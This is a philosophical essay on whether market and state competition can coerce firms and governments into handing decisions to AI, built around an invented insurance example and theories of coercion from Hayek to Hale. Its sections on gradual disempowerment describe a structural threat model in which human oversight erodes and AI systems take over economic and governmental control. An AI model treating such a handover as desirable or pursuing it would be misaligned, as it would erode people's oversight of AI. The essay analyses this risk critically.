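# Can competition coerce firms and states into handing control to AI?

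## The question and the concepts it needs

Firms and governments that hand decisions over to artificial intelligence (AI) often say they have to because their competitors are doing it. This implies that they are compelled, although in most of these cases nobody has threatened them. Philosophers usually understand coercion as getting someone to act by force or threat, and have mostly studied its use by robbers, slave owners and states. Whether competition between firms or rivalry between states can also coerce depends on how broadly coercion is defined. The answer matters because most people blame a person less for what they did under coercion and do not hold them to agreements they made under it.

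Suppose five firms insure lorries and their cargo in the same country. At first, people at all five set the premiums, settle the claims, invest the reserves and hire the staff. Then one firm lets an AI system set its premiums. The system quotes within seconds and prices the risks slightly better, so customers switch to that firm, and the others begin to follow its example. Underwriters check the quotes at first, but the checks cost money and months pass without a correction, so the firms drop them one after another. The firms then hand over claims in the same way, followed by the reserves and then hiring. The directors of every firm would have preferred all five to keep people in charge, and say so in private. No firm has threatened or made demands of another, no law requires any of this, and no firm is large enough to dictate terms to the rest. The last firm gives in after losing a third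 of its customers, and its chairman tells the staff that the firm had no choice.

The firms are invented, but Hendrycks (2023) describes a similar sequence in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, as a speculative story about companies in general. Overseers check the AI's work carefully at first, then stop after months or years without a correction. Their detailed instructions become open-ended, and eventually the systems have access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. In the story, companies and countries that resist these changes lose out to those that accept them.

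### The argument from gradual disempowerment

The fullest statement of the worry comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They start by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But much of their influence, on this account, is unintended and exists because the systems cannot run without people. Employers need workers, so money flows to households, which spend it on what they want. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Citizens have less influence over a state that is funded by oil instead of taxes, and Kulveit and colleagues take such states as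 a hint of what happens when the need for people shrinks.

AI could shrink people's influence over institutions almost everywhere. If machines do the work of clerks, managers and soldiers better or more cheaply, institutions can carry on without the people who once constrained them, and those that yield to pressure to automate eventually displace those that resist. The argument requires neither a sudden leap in AI abilities nor a plot by AI systems to seize power. People might stay rich and lose only their say over the economy's direction, or they might become unable to secure food and land.

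Kulveit and colleagues name four incentives that drive the change in the economy. The most familiar is competitive pressure, because a firm that lets AI systems make quick decisions about investment and supplies outdoes one that insists on strict human oversight. The second is scale. Each new expert takes years to train, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, so investors favour businesses that grow this way. The third is gaps in regulation. An employer owes minimum wages, safety measures and social contributions for a human worker, but very little of the kind for a machine. The fourth is expectations. Firms and individuals stop investing in skills they think AI will soon have, which leaves fewer skilled people to hire and makes the expected automation more likely.

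Only competitive pressure is rivalry in the ordinary sense. Legislators created the regulatory gap and could close it. The decline in training may matter most to the case for coercion, because it makes refusal harder over time. An insurer that holds out in the first year can still hire underwriters, but one that tries to return to human underwriting in the tenth year may find none to hire.

Kulveit and colleagues think states face similar incentives. A government that relies on people for defence, economic planning or regulation risks falling behind one that gives more of this work to AI. This worry is a form of the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions make its neighbours less safe. Governments also have reasons to automate that have little to do with rivals. AI administrators are cheap, and they do not form factions or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. A government that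 automates for these reasons but points to its rivals is giving an excuse, and any account of coercion by competition needs a way to tell such excuses from real competitive pressure.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may notice all this and still fail to agree to stop, because the pressures spill over from one system into another. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on changing laws and public opinion, which brings them further profits. Kulveit and colleagues still think intervention is possible, though they know of no concrete plan that would plausibly work.

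This argument about incentives does not measure how strongly they act. The paper's figures for wages and consumer spending describe the arrangement that AI might upset. The paper leaves it to others to measure the quantities that would show this happening, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. Later work on what is also called disempowerment does not supply these measurements. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in the real use of AI assistants, where the concern is that users come away with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgments that are not really their own. It describes the kind that Kulveit and colleagues discuss as more permanent and structural.

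The missing number, the size of the competitive penalty for resisting automation, matters especially here. The summary of *Gradual Disempowerment* states without qualification that those who resist will be displaced, but its detailed discussion states that firms that keep strict oversight face a significant disadvantage, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive". A firm that will close unless it automates has a far better claim to have had no choice than a firm that will earn somewhat less, and an argument from incentives alone cannot establish which position a firm is in.

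### Coercion, force, voluntariness, domination, handover

Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. The usual example is a robber who says "your money or your life." A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off than a baseline unless he complies. In the robber's case, the baseline is that the victim walks home with both his money and his life. Kiener notes that almost all theorists assume that only a person or a group can coerce, not circumstances alone. Robert Nozick and Friedrich Hayek both made this assumption, whereas Iris Marion Young described how many people acting within accepted rules can leave others highly vulnerable, with no one in particular to accuse.

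Everyday speech uses the word "coercion" more loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* mentions that people often describe having to take part in a capitalist economy as coercion, and sets this use aside by stipulation. That is reasonable in an encyclopedia, but it does not settle whether the fifth insurer has a grievance. The entry's more helpful remark is that coercion is both a technique that one agent uses on another and a kind of reason for which the other agent acts. The fifth insurer has something very like that reason, although nobody has used the technique on it.

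Force in the strict sense acts on the body and bypasses the will, as when a bouncer carries a drunk customer out of a bar. The insurers were not forced in this sense, since their directors met, deliberated and voted. A forced choice is one that someone makes because every alternative is unacceptable, whether or not a person arranged things that way. Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, discusses Aristotle's example of sailors who throw their cargo overboard in a storm. They choose to do it, and nobody caused the storm. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti has built a theory of markets on this idea of forced choice, and de Jasay, in *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, his review of her book, observes drily that "forcing in her scheme takes place without anyone having to do any forcing". Coercion, on the same scheme, still needs someone who coerces. So the chairman could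 be right that his firm had no choice even if nobody coerced it.

A choice is voluntary, on Olsaretti's definition, unless the person makes it because the alternatives are unacceptable. For example, two men work the same night shift under identical contracts, one because he likes the quiet and the other because he would lose his flat without the wages and can find no other work. Only the first works nights voluntarily. The definition depends on a person's actual reason for acting and so, as Colburn points out, also on what the person believes about the alternatives. It is awkward to apply to a company because Olsaretti suggests measuring acceptability by well-being, which a company does not have. Its owners and employees do, but bankruptcy may be a disaster for a 55-year-old clerk and only a nuisance for a shareholder with many other investments.

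*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) defines domination as being subject to another agent's power to interfere in one's choices at will, whether or not the agent uses it. Interference covers removing an option, replacing it with a worse one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening any of these. In Pettit's example, an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but lets him speak, so the worker speaks only by the employer's permission. Pettit is also willing to assume that when a collective body is dominated, this matters because of what it does to the individuals inside it. That is a sensible rule for thinking about firms and states under pressure generally.

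None of the five insurers holds that kind of power over another. The other four can each win customers from the fifth, but none can choose whether to ruin or spare it, and all are under the same pressure. Philosophers disagree about whether the market as a whole can dominate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) contrasts Pettit's school, which holds that being dominated means having a master, with readers of Marx who hold that market forces can take the master's place.

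Handover means transferring decisions to AI systems in a way that people cannot in practice reverse. If a shopkeeper lets software order her stock but could go back to ordering it herself, she has only delegated a task. Suppose that three years later the employee who knew the suppliers has left, and the suppliers deal only with other software. She can still turn the software off, but she would have to close the shop, so the delegation has become a handover.

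"Handover" is narrower than "loss of control". In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They stress that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, because AI has disrupted something they relied on. In a handover, the AI system takes over the decisions. This can happen gradually. The insurers handed over decisions about premiums, checks, claims, reserves and hiring one at a time, and could have reversed most of those steps when they took them. This makes it hard to say which decision competitive pressure is supposed to have coerced.

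### Three jobs for a claim of coercion

We could argue for a long time about which of these words fits the insurers and learn little. The legal philosopher Mitchell Berman offers a way to avoid this. In *The Normative Functions of Coercion Claims* (2002), he holds that people raise the question of coercion to serve "normative needs": they want some moral conclusion to follow. Kiener, drawing on Berman, distinguishes three such conclusions: that someone was wronged, that a person is less to blame for what they did under pressure, and that the consent a person gave is invalid.

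The same threat can count as coercion for one of these purposes but not for the others. In Kiener's example, someone threatens to break your window unless you kill a person. The threat wrongs you, so you can rightly complain of coercion. But it doesn't excuse the killing, because killing is far too serious to be excused by a threat to a window. If you were told only to sign a contract, the threat might still be too slight to invalidate your signature, since you could refuse and claim the cost of the window afterwards.

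Theorists disagree about why the answers differ. According to Kiener, Kimberly Ferzan thinks that the conditions for coercion are always the same but apply more strictly in some contexts. Berman thinks that a condition can matter for one purpose and be irrelevant to another. For instance, a victim can be excused only if the threat worked, since otherwise there is no coerced act to excuse, but the person who made the threat may have done wrong even if it failed. This dispute matters for the insurers. If the purposes differ only in how strictly the conditions apply, and coercion always needs a coercer, then the lack of one defeats all three claims. If Berman is right, a coercer might be necessary for the complaint but irrelevant to the excuse.

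The complaint looks like the weakest of the three claims. Garnett's *Coercion* (2018) compares two pharmacists who each ask $50 for a medicine that a patient urgently needs. One runs a private business, and the price is reasonable. The other draws a public salary, has a duty to dispense the medicine free, and wants the money as a bribe. The patient has little choice but to pay in both cases, but only the corrupt pharmacist wrongs him, because only in that case did the patient already have a right to the medicine. The fifth insurer had no right to keep its customers, and the rivals who quoted lower prices took nothing that belonged to it. It is therefore like the private pharmacist's patient, at least if one accepts the existing rules about what competitors may do to each other.

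Garnett thinks Berman's list is incomplete. Suppose a man tells the woman who loves him that he will leave her unless she breaks with her religious community. He is within his rights, since nobody has a right to be loved back, but many people would still call this coercion. Garnett argues that they mean her life goes worse because she is subject to another person's will. This broadens the concept considerably, but it does not obviously cover the insurers, who are not subject to any particular person's will.

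The excuse may still apply without a coercer. The law already has to judge people who harm others to save themselves from death or serious injury, where the cause is beyond their control and no one has threatened them. Suppose the fifth insurer's new system wrongly rejects the claims of several hundred hauliers. Its directors might plead the pressure on them, and the plea could count for something even if no rival did anything wrong. How much would depend on what the firm stood to lose and how bad the harm was. Pressure alone cannot be enough because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people have also done great harm for fame, wealth or love, and few would excuse them just because the inducement was strong.

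As for consent, the fifth insurer signed a contract that gives a supplier's system authority over its claims. A firm that buys a machine because its rivals have bought one still owes the price, and by analogy the contract stands. Garnett mentions a view of Berman's that every relevant case of invalid consent is ultimately a case of reduced responsibility, which would merge the two jobs. For the insurers, the two jobs are worth keeping apart in practice, because whether outsiders may blame the directors is a separate question from whether the directors may take their authority back. The directors' consent is also not the only consent at stake, since the hauliers whose claims the system now decides had no part in the contract.

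## The view that only an agent can coerce

Most philosophers who have written on coercion would say that nobody coerced the fifth insurer. Their reason goes back at least to Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, who treated coercion as one of several kinds of necessity. A man must eat to stay alive, but no other person imposes this need on him. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aquinas describes coercion as the necessity that arises when someone is "forced by some agent, so that he is not able to do ...".

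Aquinas meant the words about the contrary literally. A man whom others drag along by force does nothing voluntarily and is not to blame for where he ends up, but a man who acts because he fears violence still acts voluntarily. Thomas Hobbes agreed about fear, and held that agreements extorted by it are valid. The fifth insurer meets neither part of Aquinas's definition, because no agent forced it and its directors could have refused and let the firm close. Later writers mostly allow that a threat can coerce someone who could have refused, but they still require an agent to make it.

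### Serving another person's will

The economist and political philosopher Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that coercion requires both a threat of harm and an intention to bring about certain conduct by means of it. The victim still chooses, but the coercer has arranged the alternatives so that the victim will choose what the coercer wants. Hayek thinks coercion is bad because it makes the victim's knowledge and skill serve someone else's plan. He considers a man who takes a distasteful job at very low pay, from the only employer who will have him, because his family might otherwise starve. Hayek denies that the employer or anyone else coerces this man. In his view, if nobody created the man's predicament in order to make him do something, it affects his freedom in the same way as a fire or a flood.

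Hayek makes an exception for the owner of a spring in an oasis. People settle there assuming they can always buy water at a reasonable price, but then a second spring dries up and they must do whatever the owner demands or die of thirst. Hayek calls this a clear case of coercion. A famous painter who asks a very high fee coerces nobody, because people can live without a portrait.

Critics objected to the exception in two ways. Hamowy, in *Hamowy's Critique of Hayek's Concept of Freedom*, imagined a host who invites only guests who agree to wash all the silver and china afterwards. If a guest cares enough about his social standing, this ordinary bargain seems to count as coercion on Hayek's terms. Murray Rothbard, in an essay on the Mises Institute's website, objected that the owner of the spring merely refuses to make an exchange, just as the painter does.

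Hayek's 1961 answer to Hamowy, reprinted in 1981 as *Hayek's Response to Hamowy's Critique*, is more precise than the book. The coercer must be able to foresee what the other person will do, must want him to do it, and must put him in a position that he regards as worse than if the coercer had not acted. Someone who offers goods at a high price only adds an option, so he coerces nobody. Hayek admits that the case of the spring is hard to distinguish from this one. He says that people in such an emergency may count on help as a right, so refusing it except on unusual terms harms them. This is a considerable concession, because it makes coercion depend partly on what people owe each other.

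The insurers' case fails one of the three conditions, because the first firm to automate did not want the others to follow. It could foresee that they would, and its lower premiums left them worse off than before. But once it had the cheaper system, it did best if its rivals kept their underwriters and went on losing customers. A robber wants the wallet and the owner of the spring wants whatever he demands for the water, whereas the first insurer loses its advantage as soon as the pressure leads its rivals to automate.

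### Threats, offers and baselines

Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) set the pattern for most later work. In the simplified version that the Stanford Encyclopedia gives, a person P coerces a person Q out of doing an action A if and only if:

1. P aims to keep Q from choosing to do A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. The claim indicates that if Q does A, P will bring about some consequence that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it.
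4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Part of Q's reason for not doing A is to make it less likely that P will bring about the consequence.

A successful robbery meets all six conditions, with keeping the wallet as A. For the fifth insurer, let A be keeping its human underwriters. The firm gives them up, which meets the condition that Q not do A, but the case meets few of the others. Its rivals do not aim to stop it from employing people. They announce their premiums to customers without attaching any condition about the fifth firm's staff. The fifth firm automates to survive premiums that will stay low whatever it does, not to make its rivals raise them again. Someone who gives in to a threat normally expects to escape the threatened harm. A firm that gives in to competition has no such assurance, and its own cheaper quotes put more pressure on the other firms.

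Suppose instead that a much larger insurer enters the market and threatens to sell below cost until the fifth firm has to close, unless that firm buys the insurer's claims system. The firm might lose as many customers as in the original story, but all six of Nozick's conditions could now hold. In his analysis, whether the firm is coerced therefore depends on the source and purpose of the loss. The size of the loss matters only because it can give the firm a reason to comply.

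His conditions need one addition, because an offer also attaches a consequence to a choice. A travel agent's "no money, no holiday" has the same form as a robber's "your money or your life". The usual test compares the outcome the recipient likes less with the baseline. The robber's victim would be shot, which is worse than the baseline, so the robber makes a threat. The travel agent's customer would keep the money and stay at home, as they normally would, so the agent makes an offer.

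Nozick saw that a baseline can be ambiguous. In his example, a slave owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave has done. One day the owner promises not to beat him the next morning if, and only if, he does a certain task. Compared with the normal course of events, this is an offer, because a slave who refuses only gets the beating he would have gotten anyway. But it is a threat compared with what morality requires, since nobody should beat him or own him in the first place. Nozick's rule is to use the baseline that the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral baseline, in which nobody beats him, so the proposal is a threat, and if he does the task to avoid the beating, the owner has coerced him.

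The same rule can favour the normal baseline. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) discusses Nozick's case of a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 and now demands an unpleasant task as well. The dealer ought not to supply the drug at all, so against the moral baseline he takes nothing from the addict. But the addict would prefer the usual sale, and compared with that the dealer is threatening him.

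The two baselines also give different results for the fifth insurer. It is much worse off than in the year before anyone automated, but no worse off than its rivals were obliged to leave it, since they owed it no customers. Choosing the earlier year as the baseline would not show that the insurer was coerced, because a baseline is used to sort proposals into threats and offers, and its rivals have made it no proposal.

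Alan Wertheimer, whose book *Coercion* (1987) draws on American law about contracts, plea bargains and blackmail, always uses a moral baseline. His test has two parts. The proposer must indicate that if the recipient refuses, he will leave her worse off than she ought to be, which usually means violating her rights. She must also have no reasonable choice but to give in. The fifth insurer may well have no reasonable choice, at least about buying the system. But its case fails the first part of the test, because its competitors violate none of its rights by offering customers a better price.

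Moral baselines face two objections. A police officer who tells a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot threatens to do nothing wrong, so on Wertheimer's test the officer does not coerce him. Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, finds this hard to accept, because people ordinarily think that a state needs coercion and must keep private citizens from using it, even for good ends. Zimmerman objects that if coercion depends on a prior wrong, we can settle whether the labour market coerces workers only by first deciding whether the market is just, and by then nobody will care about the answer. Similarly, in the insurers' case, we would first have to decide whether the first firm was entitled to automate, and calling its conduct coercive afterwards would tell us nothing new.

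### The coercer's power

In *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson 2010), Scott Anderson argues that philosophers since Nozick have looked too much at the pressure on the victim and too little at the power that makes the pressure possible. On his account, a coercer is an agent who builds up or draws on a large advantage in power over someone and uses it to restrict broadly what that person can do, either directly, as by locking the person up, or by threatening to do so. This account requires neither a baseline nor, in the central cases, a moral judgment. The law against murder coerces even people who have never been tempted to kill anyone. A small parking fine is coercive because the state can keep raising the penalties on a driver who refuses to pay. A private club may charge its members far more for breaking its rules, but a member who does not care about belonging can usually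 leave.

Anderson illustrates the role of power with an example in which Smith demands $50 from Jones and threatens to smash Jones's car with a sledgehammer if he refuses. On Nozick's account, the important point is whether Jones believes him. Anderson asks why Jones cannot lock the car in a garage, disarm Smith, take revenge later or call the police, and what Smith would gain by smashing the car once Jones had refused. If Jones could easily protect himself and paid anyway, Anderson would be inclined to deny that Smith coerced him.

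This account can cover economic threats, because one firm, or a few acting together, may control something that people need for almost everything else they do, such as food, water, housing, credit or employment. Where there are many suppliers, Anderson doubts that one of them can threaten more than an inconvenience. None of the five insurers controls the others' access to capital, staff or customers, and any of them can answer a price cut with one of its own, so none of them coerces the fifth firm in Anderson's sense. Losing a third of its customers is more than an inconvenience for that firm, but Anderson is considering what one supplier can do by making threats. The fifth firm's losses come from four rivals who act separately and don't threaten it.

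For Anderson, the presence of a coercer matters so much partly because people can gain power over others by accident. Someone who finds a stranger at the bottom of a deep hole can demand almost anything in return for a rope. He may behave disgracefully, but he is very different from someone who dug the hole and pushed the stranger in. Society cannot prohibit bad luck, but it has a special reason to watch people who gather the means to put others in such positions.

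In a 2008 paper, Anderson adds that a coercer, unlike a natural disaster, picks his victims, looks for their weak points and raises his demands if he thinks he can get more. Giving in may strengthen him by adding to his resources and reputation. Being at another person's mercy can also be more degrading than an equally harmful misfortune. And it makes sense to shift some of the blame for what the victim did onto the coercer. Hayek also worried about what would happen to the word "coercion" without these limits. He quotes a reviewer who wrote that a seller coerces a buyer into paying the price, doing without or going elsewhere. Hayek traces this usage largely to the economist John Rogers Commons, and also refers readers to Robert Hale, a lawyer and economist. If naming a price is coercion, there is no hope of preventing it, and the word no longer identifies anything that a government could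 reasonably try to stop.

These are good reasons for distinguishing a robber from a storm, but competition is only partly like a storm. Each insurer that automates increases the pressure on those that have not, much as a victim who pays may strengthen an extortionist, whereas Aristotle's sailors did not make the wind blow harder by throwing their cargo overboard. But nobody chose the fifth firm as a target, nobody will come back to it with a larger demand, and its directors cannot pass the blame to anyone.

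Anderson states in a footnote that he and Nozick both treat coercion as an intentional act, and that theories which treat it as a fact about the social order, such as Michel Foucault's, fall outside the debate he is discussing. The fifth insurer's rivals do not count as coercers under either man's test, partly because both men started with agents. Their agreement therefore does not refute someone who starts with social structures.

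Anderson accepts that coercion does not always reduce a person's responsibility, and that other things can reduce it too. But he suggests a special reason to excuse people who were coerced. The state claims the sole right to use this sort of power, so when it fails to protect someone from a gunman, it would be unjust for it to punish that person for obeying him. The fifth insurer cannot use this argument, because no state promises to protect firms from cheaper rivals. Its directors would need a more general excuse, such as that circumstances left them only bad options.

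### Coercive offers and institutional pressure

Some philosophers deny that coercion always needs a threat. Their cases are a harder test of the majority view, because the victims, like the insurers, often welcome the proposal. Zimmerman describes an island with two factories, both with much worse jobs than those on the mainland. The owner of one factory kidnaps a man, abandons him on the beach and returns the next day to offer him work. The owner of the other factory finds the man first and offers him work on equally bad terms. Either job is better than starving, so both proposals are offers rather than threats, and both owners exploit him. But Zimmerman argues that only the kidnapper's offer is coercive, because only the kidnapper keeps the man from the better situation he would otherwise have been in. If a storm had washed the man ashore, he would have been just as unfree to look for work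 on the mainland, but nobody would have coerced him.

On Zimmerman's account, a wage offer is coercive only if employers actively prevent workers from having a feasible alternative that the workers would strongly prefer to the situation in which they receive the offer. Failing to provide that alternative is not enough. He draws the same distinction between a trader who quietly buys up all the penicillin and charges a sick man an outrageous price, and a trader who can charge that price because an accident destroyed everyone else's stock. The distinction is harder to apply in real economies. When workers in Youngstown, Ohio, tried to buy the steel plant that its owners were closing, they could not raise the capital, although a study had found the plant essentially viable. Zimmerman leaves it open whether the people who controlled the capital prevented an alternative or merely declined to help.

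The directors of the five insurers would have preferred people to stay in charge at every firm. Whether the rivals took that alternative away from the fifth firm depends on whether we consider one rival's decision to automate or all four together. If only one rival had kept its underwriters, the fifth firm would still have faced three automated competitors, but if all four had kept them, it would have been in the situation its directors wanted. Zimmerman notices the same ambiguity in a perfectly competitive labour market. A worker there can get the same wage anywhere, so one employer's offer makes no difference to them and looks coercive only if we compare it with a world without any such wage offers.

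Of these accounts, this one comes closest to finding coercion among the insurers, but it still falls short because the rivals offered the fifth firm nothing. They may also lack a coercive intention. Zimmerman compares two prosecutors who charge a suspect with a serious drug offence and later offer to accept a guilty plea to a lesser one. One believes he can prove the serious charge and would have brought it anyway. The other knows his evidence is weak and brings the charge to frighten the suspect into a deal. Zimmerman thinks only the second prosecutor's offer is coercive, although he is not sure that coercion always requires such an intention. The insurers resemble the first prosecutor, since each would have automated whether or not this put pressure on the fifth firm.

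The verdict would change if the company selling the claims system had successfully lobbied against a law requiring every insurer to keep people in charge of claims. Suppose the law was feasible and all five boards wanted it. When the company then offered the fifth firm its system, it would be in much the same position as the kidnapper with the factory. Such cases may not be rare, since Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to spend some of the proceeds on changing laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a fair objection to Zimmerman's way of describing these cases: the coercion seems to lie in the kidnapping or the obstruction, not in the offer that follows. On either description, though, there is an agent who can be accused of coercion.

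Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), went further than Zimmerman. In his best-known example, a rich man offers to pay for the operation that will save a poor woman's child if she sleeps with him. The man did not cause the illness or her poverty. Feinberg still calls the offer coercive, because it leaves her no choice but to comply or suffer an unacceptable consequence. As Kiener notes, Feinberg drops Zimmerman's requirement that the man has kept her from something better.

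Feinberg measures coercion largely by how much pressure the person feels, so even a sufficiently tempting offer can be coercive, as can the threat of a pat on the back to somebody who is terrified of being touched. The fifth insurer's directors were certainly under pressure, but Feinberg also requires someone who has taken control of the relevant options. The rich man meets this requirement because he decides whether the woman can both refuse him and save her child, whereas no rival decides whether the fifth firm can both keep its underwriters and survive. A sole supplier of claims systems could have a power like the rich man's and use it to impose harsh terms. The supplier would then have coerced the firm into accepting those terms, but competition would still have created the firm's need for a system.

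Anderson, who holds the majority view, has tried to widen it. He ends the main account in his 2008 paper by suggesting that physical force could be a model for understanding "more structural or convention-based powers". Anderson (2016) takes this up by asking whether the enforcement approach can cover the demands that credit card companies make on customers, universities make on students, and European financial institutions made on Greece. These cases seem coercive to him, though they do not look like robbery. In *Coercion as enforcement, and the social organization of power relations*, an earlier version of the 2016 paper, he describes the Greek case as a demand that the government adopt austerity or leave the monetary union.

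Greece's creditors were institutions, but they knew what they wanted from the Greek government and said so. A firm under pressure to automate could be in a similar position. If the few reinsurers that cover large losses all refused to deal with any insurer that still employed human underwriters, the fifth firm would face a demand from organisations that could put it out of business. Its four competitors have made no such demand, and they would not mind if it kept its underwriters and continued to lose customers to them.

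## The view that owners and the state coerce together

Greece's creditors were few, powerful and explicit about what they wanted. Robert Hale (1923), in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, argued that coercion is much more common than such cases suggest, because ordinary buying, selling and hiring are coercive too, and that the state takes part in nearly all of it. The essay reviews a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted a government that prevents violence and fraud, enforces contracts, regulates monopolies and does little else to direct industry. Hale thought such a government would coerce people a good deal and let them coerce each other a good deal, although it seems to coerce very little and to prevent private coercion.

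Hale begins with what a government does when it protects property. Carver described this as stopping other people from using force against the owner. But the law also forbids people to use the owner's goods peacefully without consent, and the state stands ready to enforce that ban by force. The owner can lift the ban for a particular person and can set a price for doing so. That person may then do what the owner asks simply because the alternative is worse.

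Hale gives a trivial example, someone who pays five cents for a bag of peanuts, and a serious one, a worker without property. No law forbids this worker to eat, but the law forbids him to eat food that belongs to someone else, and all food belongs to someone. Other people also own the land he would need to grow his own food and the equipment he would need to make goods for sale. They won't let him use any of it without money, which he can get only by accepting some employer's terms. Hale concludes that the law of property coerces him into working for factory owners. Hayek later compared a similar worker's predicament to a fire or a flood, but unlike those, the worker's predicament depends on courts and police to continue.

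Workers and customers also put pressure on owners. Workers can withhold their labour and customers their money, so an owner has to give both better terms than he would like. Hale contrasts an employer who pays high wages with a slave owner who feeds his slaves so that they can work. The slave owner responds only to what Hale calls "the impersonal coercion by the facts of nature", whereas the employer gives in to what other people want. Each person's income then depends on how strongly he can press others and how well he can resist them. Twenty years later, *Bargaining, Duress, and Economic Liberty* (Hale, 1943) described the sale of a pair of shoes in the same way. The seller threatens to keep the shoes, the buyer threatens to keep the money, and each gives way to the other, even if they are friendly and the price is so standard that nobody haggles.

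Hale insisted that calling an act coercive does not condemn it. He had considered the alternative of using the word only for threats to violate a duty. If the duty is legal, every legal system forbids private coercion by definition, and there is nothing left to investigate. If the duty is moral, we have to judge the pressure wrong before we can call it coercive, a difficulty that Zimmerman raised about moral baselines almost sixty years later.

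### Customers, lenders and investors

A firm depends on money that other people own and may take elsewhere. When a haulier's insurance policy runs out, the law lets him buy the next one from another insurer. The first insurer's bank may refuse to renew a loan, and its shareholders may sell their shares. If the directors tried to keep any of this money without the owner's consent, a court would stop them. Carver called the influence of customers' spending on production "price persuasion". Hale replied that, by the same reasoning, the government persuades smokers to pay the tobacco tax.

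So the fifth insurer has coercers after all, many of them and each weak. A haulier with a dozen lorries who leaves to save a little on his premiums does the firm almost no harm, but when a third of the customers have left, the directors give in. The hauliers need no opinion about AI. They ask only for cheaper cover, and the firm automates because it sees no other way to provide it. Oddly, the hauliers have then pressed the firm into installing the system that will decide their own claims. A lender could demand automation itself, by renewing its loan only if the firm replaces its underwriters, much as the creditors demanded austerity.

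The directors' long deliberations do not show that they were free of pressure. *Beyond Liberty* (Hafiz 2016), a history of economic coercion in law, recounts a case in which Missouri charged a railway company a large fee for permission to issue bonds, which the company could not have sold without that permission. The state's highest court thought the company had applied voluntarily. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the United States Supreme Court, disagreed, because people under duress also act in their own interest when they choose the lesser of two evils. The case shows that a court can treat a company as acting under duress even though the company weighed its options and chose sensibly. It does not show that customers can coerce, because the pressure came from a public body.

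### Whether a rival's better offer is coercive

The first insurer is harder to fit into this view. It withheld nothing that the fifth firm wanted to use, and it demanded nothing. Hale's closest case is a man whom others pay to stay out of a business. Most people would say that such a man makes a threat only if he planned to enter the business just to collect the payment. Hale thinks this distinction is a moral judgment about whether the man deserves the money. In 1943 he cites an English judge, Lord Wright, who thought the owner of a chain of shops could lawfully offer not to open a branch if the local tradesmen compensated him. On Hale's account, the tradesmen would be paying under a threat, though a lawful one.

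So the first insurer would have been coercing the fifth firm into paying if it had offered to leave its system switched off in return for a yearly fee. It made no such offer, but it did strengthen the customers' pressure. Hale observes that an employer's threat to withhold wages works better the harder it is for the worker to find another job. Similarly, a haulier's threat to leave works better if another insurer is quoting a lower premium. On this reading, the customers do the coercing and the first insurer gives them an alternative, much as a second factory in a town gives one to workers whom the first treats badly.

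Hale's later work supports a broader reading. According to Hafiz, he came to understand coercion as the effect of other people's behaviour, individual or combined, that replaces complete autonomy with a choice among alternatives they have shaped. This would make the first insurer a coercer even though it wanted nothing from the fifth, along with anyone who buys the last loaf in a shop. The narrower reading is easier to defend because it keeps the idea that a coerced party complies with somebody's terms, and under it the insurers' market still involves coercion.

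Either way, Hale would not accept that competition among five firms removes coercive power. Samuels (1973), drawing partly on Hale's private papers, reports in *The Economy as a System of Power and Its Legal Bases* that Hale thought competition limits what owners can charge, and that a fall in price may bring a good within reach of people who could not afford it before. But however many sellers a market has, some buyers may have much more money than others. Even if no one in the market can set the price, a company with four hundred lorries has far more influence over how insurers handle claims than a man with two, and a claims handler about to lose her job has hardly any.

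### The kidney objection

Hale's argument is popular again. Progressive legal scholars use it against capitalism, and so do some conservatives who have turned against liberalism. One such conservative, the journalist Sohrab Ahmari, writes that a few owners subject those without assets to "pervasive coercion" (quoted in Reason magazine).

In *Are Markets Coercive?*, the philosopher Matt Zwolinski (2026) objects that the argument counts too much as coercion. The state enforces people's legal right to exclude others from their bodies as well as from their land and goods. Suppose a patient will die without a kidney, and a healthy person with a suitable one refuses to donate. The refusal limits what the patient can do, and the state backs it with force. If this is enough for coercion, the healthy person is coercing the dying patient, which Zwolinski considers absurd.

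Hale could have accepted part of the objection. He already counted the power to withhold one's labour as a coercive weapon, and labour comes from the body as much as a kidney does. He did not use "coercion" as a reproach, so he could call the refusal coercive and still think it entirely proper. He could also avoid that conclusion, because in his 1923 examples people comply with someone's terms, and a person who just says no has set none. Someone who asked $100,000 for the kidney would have set terms, and many people would find the word "coercion" less strange in that case. The objection is therefore strongest against the broad reading, which is also the reading needed to count the first insurer as a coercer.

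Zwolinski, who published the full argument in the journal *Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, is equally critical of libertarians who say that voluntary exchange is by definition never coercive. He argues that they have built their view of people's rights into the word "coercion", so they will convince only those who already share that view. They also cannot use coercion to explain why a competitive market is better than a monopoly, because neither is coercive on their definition. They could still prefer competition because it lowers prices, but that reason has nothing to do with freedom.

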